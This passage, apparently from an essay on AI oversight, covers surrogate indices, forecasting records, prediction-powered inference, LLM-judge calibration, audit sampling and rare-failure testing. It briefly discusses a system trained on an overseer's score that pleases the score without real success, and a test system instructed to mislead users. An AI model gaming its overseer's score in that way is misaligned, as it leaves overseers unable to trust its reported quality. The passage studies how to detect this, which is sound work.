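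Failures of comparability do less harm when they shift every region's prediction by the same amount. If every prediction is $1,000 too high, the error cancels out when the owner subtracts one group's predictions from the other's. But if the predictions value an order at $40 when it is worth $10, they overstate the adviser's effect by $30 for every extra order.

### Six quarters of data in place of nine years

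Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence, a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial gave 4,405 people access to the programme and left 1,040 without it. Over the next nine years, access raised the share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points in an average quarter, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The researchers hid Riverside's late outcomes and used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn to predict them. They asked how many quarters of early data would have been enough.

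| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate for nine years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The programme's benefit faded, so assuming that the early effect would last would have nearly doubled the estimate. The index was also more precise than the direct nine-year estimate, because it leaves out later changes in employment that the early outcomes do not predict. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in standard error, although their table of estimates shows a larger one, from 1.2 points to 0.6.

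The result is impressive, but an analyst at the time could not have known that six quarters would be enough. The estimates were still rising from quarter to quarter. Stopping after three quarters would have given an estimate of 4.2 points, which is clearly wrong despite its standard error of only 0.4.

After restoring the hidden data, the researchers could also test both assumptions. Surrogacy passed at six quarters, but comparability failed because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and background. The estimate may still have been close because a gap of this kind largely cancels if it is similar for everyone. Without assuming surrogacy, the researchers could only use the early data to place the effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. The estimate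 therefore depended mostly on the assumptions, and the researchers needed the late outcomes to confirm that relying on them had worked.

Developing the prediction also took nine years, because it needed nine years of outcomes from the other three counties. The method can therefore save time only for later programmes. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results, so that people testing a new job-training scheme could look up which early outcomes to use.

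### Nine trials in poorer countries

A single success could be luck. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials in development economics, with late outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The programmes included cash transfers, deworming pills and psychotherapy. The researchers tried ten versions of the index, from a regression on a single early outcome to machine-learning methods that selected from many early outcomes.

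All ten versions of the method underestimated the effects on average. The true effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations of the outcome, and the estimates fell short by between 0.05 and 0.07, so even the best version's estimates averaged only a little over half the true effect. For three of the ten, the shortfall could have been due to chance. The estimates were more precise than those from the full trials, however, with standard errors that averaged 52% as large.

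Bernard and colleagues made the test fairly easy. They learned each prediction from the untreated group of the same trial, so comparability should hold about as well as it ever does. That points to surrogacy as the main problem. For example, deworming might raise adult income partly by keeping children in school and partly by improving their social skills, and researchers who measure only schooling would miss the rest of the benefit.

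The paper also cites predictions that stay too close to the average as a cause, but this is less convincing, at least as a separate explanation. Any sensible forecast from incomplete information varies less than the outcome does, and that alone does not bias a comparison of group averages. The comparison becomes biased when the early outcomes fail to capture the treatment's effect, or when the prediction method shrinks the weights on those outcomes too far.

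More surprisingly, better predictions did not give better estimates of the effects. The correlation between predicted and actual late outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 and was not clearly related to the size of the bias. A family's wealth may predict very well whether a child finishes school, but if the programme doesn't change the family's wealth, that prediction can't be used to measure the programme's effect. A process score has the same fault if it predicts success only because it reflects how easy the task was.

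Errors tended to be larger for complicated programmes and for longer waits, but neither pattern was clear with so few trials. The trials were probably also favourable cases, because researchers are more likely to return after ten years if the early results were good and seemed likely to last.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound, but this would be unsafe as a general rule because the bias can also be upward. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers older data in which early success attracted further investment. If a firm sends its best salespeople to customers who buy early, those customers will spend more later, and the index will count the whole increase as an effect of the early purchase. The index will then overstate the effect of a new treatment that raises early purchases without bringing the salespeople. Unmeasured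 causes of both early and late outcomes also create bias, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction that uses other variables as stand-ins for them.

### Two weeks in place of two months at Netflix

The method looks much better over short periods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 randomised tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 variants. They used 14 days of data on a measure to predict its average over 63 days. The average error was close to zero, and the index led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

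The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched about 79% of the full-length results. The results for launches are more informative. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also passed the 63-day test, and none proved significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the changes that passed that test. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more experiments to make up for the good changes the index missed, and that the shorter tests would leave room for up to 300% more.

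Netflix had several advantages over the development economists. It was predicting a 63-day average from the first 14 days of the same measure, and those days were already part of the average. It could also learn how to make the prediction from data on the same users just before the test, or from a similar test. AI developers are in much the same position as Netflix if they want to know whether a week of good ratings predicts two months of good ratings, but they are closer to the economists' position if they want to know whether well-rated research plans lead to discoveries.

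*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 15 online platforms, including Netflix, shared their experience. Most participants thought that effects rarely switch between good and bad over time. The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and similar content. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A process score that rewards whatever pleases an overseer at first could fail in the same way.

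Participants generally agreed that an index works only for experiments of the same kind as those it was built from, so a rule learned from changes to notifications can give wrong predictions about changes to ranking. One participant described how teams can make a good rule fail by acting on it. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seventh day, which raises day 7 activity without raising day 60 activity.

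Sigerson and colleagues preferred to learn the rule from past experiments rather than ordinary records, but few platforms have run enough long experiments. Those that exist are also a biased sample, because teams quickly stop changes that look bad, which leaves little evidence on whether a poor early result would have lasted. They conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and add that even a few are valuable for checking an index.

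### Does skill at short range carry over to long range?

An overseer might trust a forecaster's view of 2050 because they did well on questions about next year. The overseer is then using the forecaster's short-range record as a proxy for long-range accuracy, and testing that proxy requires forecasts made decades ago.

Long-range forecasts are often hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. To score it, somebody has to decide what rate counts and find a record of it. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecast included no margin for deciding whether that was close enough.

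*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses better data. In 1988 and 1997, researchers asked specialists and well-educated non-specialists for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

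| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Nuclear specialists did clearly better than the others, and they beat a rule that always forecast the rate at which such changes actually occurred. Specialists on borders had no advantage. Errors grew about 2.5 times faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons. Accuracy therefore lasted longer on the topic where specialists had an advantage from the start, which gives some support to trusting the long-range forecasts of people with short-range skill.

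That support is weak. It rests on two topics, and the study did not test whether the forecasters who did best over 5 years also did best over 25. The nuclear questions depended on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecast periods also overlap. Pakistan's 1998 tests counted for the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997, and no country on the 1997 list became a nuclear power after the tenth year, so the 25-year forecasts did not separately test who could foresee a change. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

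The same people also gave probabilities for nuclear war. Nuclear specialists put the risk within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. A single war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a worse average score than the others (0.85 against 0.73) over their 10- and 25-year forecasts. The two groups hardly differed on the risk over the next 100 years, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group has the better record doesn't help in choosing between their 100-year forecasts.

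A larger test is under way. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on long-term risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records on other questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

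Experts and superforecasters both expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models later reached on three benchmarks, while superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. The superforecasters' excellent record on other subjects did not carry over to AI, even for forecasts only three years ahead. The questions about the rest of the century are still unresolved, so the tournament cannot yet show whether its best short-range forecasters are right about them.

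### Replaying the past

Developers can shorten the wait by training a language model only on text written before a past date, such as the end of 1995. The model makes forecasts or plans for the following years and explains its reasoning. Somebody scores the reasoning, and the developers look up what happened, so they can check a 25-year forecast the same day.

Such a model could also serve as the overseer. A person who reviews a 1995 business plan today knows which kinds of internet company survived, and cannot set that knowledge aside. A model trained only on text written by 1995 can rate the plan on what people knew at the time. Comparing its ratings with the results would directly test approval in MONA's sense.

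The test fails if later knowledge leaks in. A web page dated 1995 may include a paragraph that somebody added in 2005. A scanned book may have a modern introduction. The people who choose the questions know which topics turned out to matter. Suppose a model with no skill has seen the answers to one in five yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. Its accuracy will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%, which looks like modest skill.

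Leaked answers can also make a useless process score look valid, because a model that knows the answer can easily write a convincing argument for it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 forecasts are leaked, and that these are all correct and all get high scores. The other 80 are right half the time and split evenly between high and low scores, with no relation to accuracy. Then 40 of the 60 high-scored forecasts are right (67%), compared with 20 of the 40 low-scored ones (50%). The difference would disappear on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

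Developers can look for leaks by asking the model about later facts that it couldn't have worked out by reasoning, such as the winners of sports finals. Correct answers well above chance would reveal a leak, but wrong answers don't prove that the rest of the text has no leaks. It is safer to use questions that can be answered only after the model's training data ends, as Karvetski and colleagues did in a 2025 experiment. *WORLDREASONER* likewise left out questions that its models' training data might have covered. But the forecasts in such a test can reach only as far ahead as the time since training ended, which is usually short for a current model.

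Even a clean replay has limits. Far less digital text survives from before 1995 than from after it, so the model may be weaker than current systems and make different mistakes. There is also only one history to test on, so many questions can depend on the same event. A thousand questions about the economy of 2009 mostly depend on one financial crisis, and a model that happened to predict it would do well on hundreds of them.

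### The need for a completed past case

The surrogate index, the short-range record and the replay all require someone to have waited for late outcomes at least once. That wait was 63 days for Netflix and nine years for job training. To learn in 2026 which early signs predict a policy's effects after 30 years, researchers have to use policies that began in 1996 or earlier and assume that those signs still predict the same effects.

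The assumption that a completed case is comparable to a new one is easier to defend when both are job-training schemes than when the new one is a plan to control AI systems more capable than any that exist. No such plan has yet been completed. Researchers can borrow a completed case from another field, perhaps software security or nuclear safety, but they have no late outcomes from an AI control plan to check whether the two are comparable.

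## How much can a small sample of real outcomes show?

People who can't get the outcome of every case can often get it for a few. The firm's owner could have 1,000 of the AI adviser's recommendations scored in an afternoon, then pay an accountant to work out whether 200 of them, chosen at random, made money. Those 200 form an audit sample. Without any scores, they give an estimate of the success rate with a standard error (the typical distance between estimate and truth) of

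√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of outcomes. With 200 outcomes and a success rate near one half, this is about 3.5 percentage points. The scores can make the estimate more precise, but often by very little.

### Combining many scores with a few outcomes

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine the two. It needs a prediction for every case, which could be a calibrated process score, and real outcomes for a random sample:

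estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (outcome − prediction) over the audited cases

Suppose the predictions average 70% over all 1,000 recommendations. On the 200 audited ones they average 72%, but 60% of those succeeded. The predictions were 12 points too high on the audited recommendations, so the estimated success rate for all 1,000 is 70 − 12 = 58%.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all the random samples the owner might have drawn. This holds however bad the predictions are, because a random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of their average error. If the predictor gave every case a 100% chance of success and 60% of the audit sample succeeded, the average error would be 60 − 100 = −40 points. The estimate would then be 100 − 40 = 60%, the same as from the audit sample alone.

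Predictions can improve the estimate by correcting for chance differences between the audited sample and the rest. In the example, the audited recommendations had slightly higher predictions than the rest, so the sample was probably slightly better than average, and the estimate drops from 60% to 58%. If the predictions were unrelated to success, this adjustment would only add noise. When there are many more scored cases than outcomes, the standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the prediction errors divided by √n, compared with the standard deviation of the outcomes divided by √n when no predictions are used.

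Survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to other quantities and tested it with modern machine-learning models. With satellite-based predictions, they needed 21 labels, mostly from field visits, to show that part of the Amazon had lost forest, compared with 35 without the predictions. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels instead of 449, but a study of health insurance still needed 5,569 instead of 6,653. In every application, treating the predictions as real outcomes gave an answer that missed the true value.

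### How many outcomes a score can save

A noisy predictor can make the estimate less precise than one from the audit sample alone. If the owner predicted success or failure by tossing a coin, the variance would double and the standard error would rise from 3.5 points to 5. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight that is estimated from the data and shrinks towards zero if the predictions are poor. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

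Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule for planning an audit. With the best weight and a large supply of scored cases,

outcomes needed with predictions / outcomes needed without ≈ 1 − R²

where R is the correlation between prediction and outcome. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the outcomes. A correlation of 0.19, which is what Karvetski and colleagues found between reasoning scores and the accuracy of single forecasts, saves less than 4%. An owner with 200 outcomes and unlimited scores of that quality would know about as much as one with 207 outcomes and no scores.

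In the earlier two-system example, the score has an R² of 0.17 for System A but only 0.02 for System B, the version trained on the score. Using the scores therefore reduces the number of outcomes needed by about a sixth for System A and by almost nothing for System B.

In very small audits, the same few outcomes must also be used to estimate how much weight to give the predictions. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats the plain average only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of outcomes. If the correlation is 0.19, the audit needs at least 30 outcomes. The paper also finds that using one small sample both to choose the weight and to estimate the average tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the sample in half and using each half to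 set the weight for the other avoids this, but raises the minimum to 60.

The benefit of correction may also be limited for the most capable systems, where good judges are scarce. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that when a judge is only as accurate as the system it judges, correction can at best halve the number of reference labels needed.

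### Causal Judge Evaluation

Prediction-powered inference corrects the predictions separately for each system, so each system needs its own outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan try to reuse one calibration for several systems. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, begins with a sample of outcomes from one system. It fits a curve that turns a judge's score into an expected outcome and never falls as the score rises. It then applies the curve to the scores of other systems and checks a small audit sample from each, testing whether

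average of (outcome − calibrated prediction) = 0

If a system fails, the developers either recalibrate with its own outcomes or stop quoting a success rate for it.

The curve can take account of other features, such as the length of an answer. Many judges favour long answers, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that subtracting a penalty for length made rankings worse on a set of summaries where people also rated the longer ones higher. The share of the best summaries that the method identified fell from 52% to 43%. Landesberg and Narayan let the sampled outcomes determine how much length matters, which raised the share of pairs of systems ranked in the right order from 91.8% to 94.4%.

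Developers who fit the curve and measure its errors on the same outcomes will underestimate the errors. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the outcomes into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. They found this consistently more powerful than reserving some outcomes for training. Landesberg and Narayan use the same method.

The main benchmark has 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous language models. Five systems answered every prompt: a Llama model, a second run of the same model, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and one instructed to confuse and mislead the user. A cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored all the answers. The "real outcomes" were GPT-5's ratings, not anything that happened to users, and GPT-5 had the same instructions as GPT-4.1 nano.

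With these ratings for 5% of cases, the method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. Its average over all sample sizes and shares of rated cases was 94%, compared with 91% for the raw scores. Five systems form only ten pairs, and four of those include the deliberately unhelpful one. A method that recognised the unhelpful system and guessed the order of the rest would get 70% on average.

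The results for uncertainty are more impressive. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, but the intervals built from raw scores contained it in none of 50 runs. Thousands of scores had made the intervals very narrow without removing the judge's bias. Landesberg and Narayan note that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) independently found the same total failure. Calibrated intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact still contained the true value in only 15% to 52% of runs, because a curve fitted to a few dozen ratings is itself uncertain. Refitting the curve on thousands of resampled datasets and correcting for its average error raised the share to about 95%.

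Only the unhelpful system failed the audit. It still ranked last, so the failure affected the estimate of its quality but not its rank.

In a smaller experiment with real outcomes, five systems wrote short programs, GPT-4o-mini predicted whether each program would work, and unit tests checked whether it did. Two of the four new systems failed the audit. One was deliberately unhelpful, and its success rate was 28 points below the prediction. The other was GPT-4o-mini itself, whose success rate was 6.5 points below what its own calibrated scores predicted. For the two systems that passed, calibration on 49 outcomes reduced the typical error from 4.8 points to 3.9, and calibration on 244 reduced it to 1.9. But their success rates were 87.2% and 87.4%, and the original system's was 87.4%. Assuming no change would have been almost exactly right, so the experiment provides little evidence about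 how well a reused calibration can measure a real change.

### What 200 outcomes reveal about System B

In the two-system example, the calibration from System A predicted that System B would succeed on 76% of tasks, but B succeeded on 52.5%. An audit of 200 random tasks would measure B's success rate with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The forecast has a standard error of about 1.6 points, because A's success rates come from only 500 tasks at each score level. Together these give the gap a standard error of about 3.9 points. The gap is 23.5 points, six times as large, so the owner would almost certainly detect it.

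Smaller errors are much harder to detect. The table leaves out the forecast's uncertainty and uses the same factor of 2.8 as for the AI Consult trial, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the error.

| Audited outcomes | Standard error (points) | Smallest error reliably detected (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 20 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 14 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 2 |

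Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 outcomes per system. For yes-or-no outcomes like these, that is enough to catch a calibration that has broken down, but a calibration that passes with 50 outcomes could still be off by more than ten points.

The same 200 outcomes would probably not convince the owner that the training did harm. B's 52.5% is 7.5 points below A's 60%, but even with all 1,000 of A's outcomes, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points, so the difference falls just short of the usual standard for significance. Detecting it reliably would take about 520 outcomes from B. The owner would learn that the forecast of 76% was badly wrong, but not whether to go back to System A.

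Running both systems on the same tasks can help, since neither can then benefit from an easier batch. According to Chen and colleagues, this paired design depends on how well the difference between the two systems' scores predicts the difference between their outcomes. That correlation can be much stronger or much weaker than the correlation between scores and outcomes within either system.

The average error can also be zero because large errors cancel out. If a system's high-scored work succeeds 20 percentage points less often than predicted and an equal amount of low-scored work succeeds 20 points more often, the system passes, though its scores are no longer useful for deciding which recommendations to double-check. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the errors separately within ten bands of the score, but an audit of 200 outcomes leaves only about 20 in each band.

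### Errors that a larger audit won't fix

All these calculations assume that the audited cases are a random sample with correctly recorded outcomes. When outcomes arrive late, the sample is often not random, because successes and failures become known at different speeds. Suppose that after three months the owner knows about 60% of System B's failures but only 20% of its successes, since a bad contract collapses quickly and a good one takes a year to pay. Out of 1,000 tasks, the owner would know of 285 failures and 105 successes, a success rate of 27% instead of 52.5%. Correcting by score does not help, because the high-scored tasks with known outcomes are just as unrepresentative (29% successes instead of 55%). If easy tasks finish first, the known outcomes make the success rate look too high instead.

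Landesberg and Narayan measured how much a distorted mix can matter. They calibrated on samples in which the share of one outcome was 30% or 70% instead of the true 51%, and the estimates moved by up to 14 points. An older correction for imperfect medical tests, by Rogan and Gladen, stayed close to the truth. It uses the share of successes that score high (a), the share of failures that score high (b) and the share of all cases that score high (h):

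success rate = (h − b) / (a − b)

For System B, a is 94.3%, b is 85.3% and h is 90%, which gives the correct 52.5%. The early outcomes would be enough to estimate a and b, provided that how quickly an outcome arrives depends only on whether it is a success. But a and b are so close together that an error of two points in either one can move the answer by more than ten points. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison, where the judge separated the outcomes much better, this method's intervals were still nine times as wide as those from their own method.

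It is safer to choose the audit cases when the work is done and wait for all of them. If the owner wants the success rate after a year, each case should count only after a full year, even if it failed in the first week. Some outcomes may never arrive. If 40 of the 200 are missing and 84 of the other 160 are successes, the success rate could be anywhere from 42% to 62%, depending on what happened to the missing ones.

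Auditors can also introduce bias if they know the score. Whether a recommendation "worked" is often debatable, and an accountant who knows that the overseer scored it highly may be more inclined to call it a success. If the accountant counted one in five of System B's high-scored failures as successes, B's recorded success rate would rise from 52.5% to 60.6%, slightly above System A's true 60%, and the damage from the training would not show in the records. The owner should define success in writing before the results arrive, and hide both the score and the system's name from whoever applies the definition.

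### Choosing the cases

Cases can have different chances of selection, as long as each chance is known. A simple random sample of 200 from System B's 1,000 tasks would contain about 20 low-scored ones, too few to learn much about them. The owner could instead audit 100 high-scored tasks and all 100 low-scored ones. To estimate the overall rate, the owner would then weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so each audited high-scored task counts as nine. The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 30% = 52.5%, while the unweighted average would be 42.5%. The standard error of the overall rate rises from 3.5 points to 4.5, but the estimate for low-scored work becomes more than twice as precise.

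Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of being selected. If the firm acts only on high-scored recommendations, it never learns how the low-scored ones would have done, so it can't tell whether it is rejecting good advice. To find out, it would have to carry out a few low-scored recommendations chosen at random, at least where a failure would do little harm.

How many cases to score for each outcome depends on the costs. Landesberg and Narayan derive the most efficient ratio of outcomes (m) to scored cases (n):

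m / n = √(cost of a score / cost of an outcome) × √(calibration variance / scoring variance)

The two variances measure how much uncertainty comes from having few outcomes and how much from having few scored cases. In their benchmark, a score cost about a sixteenth as much as a GPT-5 rating. The best share of cases to rate was about 17%, more than three times the 5% used for their headline result. If an outcome cost 10,000 times as much as a score and the variances stayed the same, the best share would be about 0.7%.

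### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes the system, the judge and the tasks as they were when the work was done. Developers therefore need a new audit whenever they retrain the system, change its instructions, replace the judge or give the system a new kind of task. Frequent testing produces more false alarms, since on average one in 20 sound systems tested at the usual 5% level will fail by chance. Landesberg and Narayan allowed for this by using a stricter level of 1.25% for each of their four tests.

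The relation between score and outcome can also drift without any deliberate change, for instance when customers or competitors start to behave differently. Suppose the success rate of high-scored recommendations falls by four percentage points a year and results take three years to arrive. By the time an audit of this year's recommendations is complete, it will overstate the current success rate by 12 percentage points, and auditing more of them will not reduce that error. Landesberg and Narayan recommend repeating the test on new batches of outcomes, but their benchmark did not follow any system over time. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* leaves such shifts to future work.

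The owner can detect some changes sooner. If the judge rescores a fixed set of old recommendations every month, any change in the scores must come from the judge. The owner can also use early results, such as first-quarter orders, as a warning about the adviser itself, subject to the assumptions behind the surrogate index.

For late outcomes, the owner can select a few cases every week instead of auditing a large batch occasionally. Four random recommendations a week make 208 a year. After the first three years, results arrive weekly, so the owner can spot a run of bad ones before the next scheduled audit. The owner needs to start selecting cases before anyone doubts the score, because starting only then would mean waiting another three years for the first result.

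## What can be checked when failure is rare?

An audit of 200 random outcomes can show that a system succeeds about half the time. It is nearly useless for detecting a failure that happens once in 10,000 jobs, because the sample has only a 2% chance of containing one. Even the AI Consult trial, with more than 9,000 patients, was too small to determine whether a 2% failure rate had changed.

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

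(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing the same limit takes about 47,000 trials.

The test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails on average once in 30,000 trials is three times as safe as it needs to be, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a 30,000-trial test.

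### How far self-driving cars have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for cars in *Driving to safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2016.

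That fleet became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crash count with the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below follow from the differences it published between the two.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
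|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

So ordinary driving has made serious injuries measurable, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths alone. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed that nobody died. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) mentions a motorcyclist who hit the back of a Waymo in September 2025, landed in the path of another car and died. Waymo may not have been to blame, but the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the same claim needs about 435 million miles.

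The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, made its own comparison with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes to count. They could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo disclosed its mileage.

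Small subsets of the record still show very little. In Atlanta, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles. A typical driver would have had about 1.2 on average over that distance, but would have had none about 30% of the time.

The totals also combine many versions of the software, so Waymo can't use them to tell whether the next version is safe. It uses a safety case for that, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The crash record later provides good evidence that the release process as a whole lets through safe software. But Waymo can't use it to check whether the versions it held back were any worse, because those never carried passengers.

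### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aircraft regulators want each catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation of this number. A hundred aircraft of one type might fly 10 million hours in total, and each aircraft might have a hundred ways to fail catastrophically. If each kind of failure occurs once in a billion hours, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the type is about one.

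By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an even stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

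Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment, fitted a trend to the failure rate as bugs were removed, and extended it to the target rate. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones get steadily harder to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

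Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate,

P(no failure in the next s hours | t clean hours) = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. Even odds of lasting a billion hours require a billion hours without a failure. A tester with a strong prior belief in the software needs fewer, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that belief. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of lasting a million must more or less believe beforehand that the software will last that long. Repairs make matters worse, because they can introduce new faults and the earlier test hours apply to the old program. Retraining an AI system raises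 the same problem.

Engineers get very reliable hardware by duplicating unreliable parts, and some hoped to do the same with separately written programs. If two programs each fail independently on one in 10,000 inputs, both fail on the same input once in 100 million. In experiments, the gain was much smaller. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

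Butler and Finelli find one exception. If a system handles only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure within about 1.3 years, even at the target failure rate. This doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. The exception looks more promising for an AI adviser that makes one recommendation a day in use but can run thousands of times an hour in testing. But testers also have to find out whether each answer was right, which takes years for a business recommendation.

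Designers can also avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance from 1991 for nuclear plants, which said that a safety assessment should never assume software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. Testing can support a claim of 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 failure-free demands, which is a feasible number to run.

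### How aviation certifies the process

Aviation kept its one-in-a-billion target but stopped trying to measure software against it. A draft of DO-178B, the software standard published in 1992, said that no available method could estimate the rate of software errors with enough confidence, so it set no numerical limit (quoted by Littlewood and Strigini). The standard instead requires evidence of how developers did the work. The current version, DO-178C, dates from December 2011 and, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, made only modest changes to the core of DO-178B.

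Developers classify software by the harm its failure could cause, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect). DO-178B set 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. Developers must plan the work, write down the requirements, trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and control every change. People outside the development team must do some of the checks. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in the program's decisions can affect the result. Developers derive these tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests cover, so they also find code that no requirement calls for.

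This is process-based oversight of engineers. Rushby had earlier summed up its reasoning in *Scientific Certification* as "we'll show how hard we've tried". He also points out that the levels correspond to tolerable failure rates while the objectives all concern whether the code is correct, and that nothing in the standard explains why more checks of correctness should yield a particular rate.

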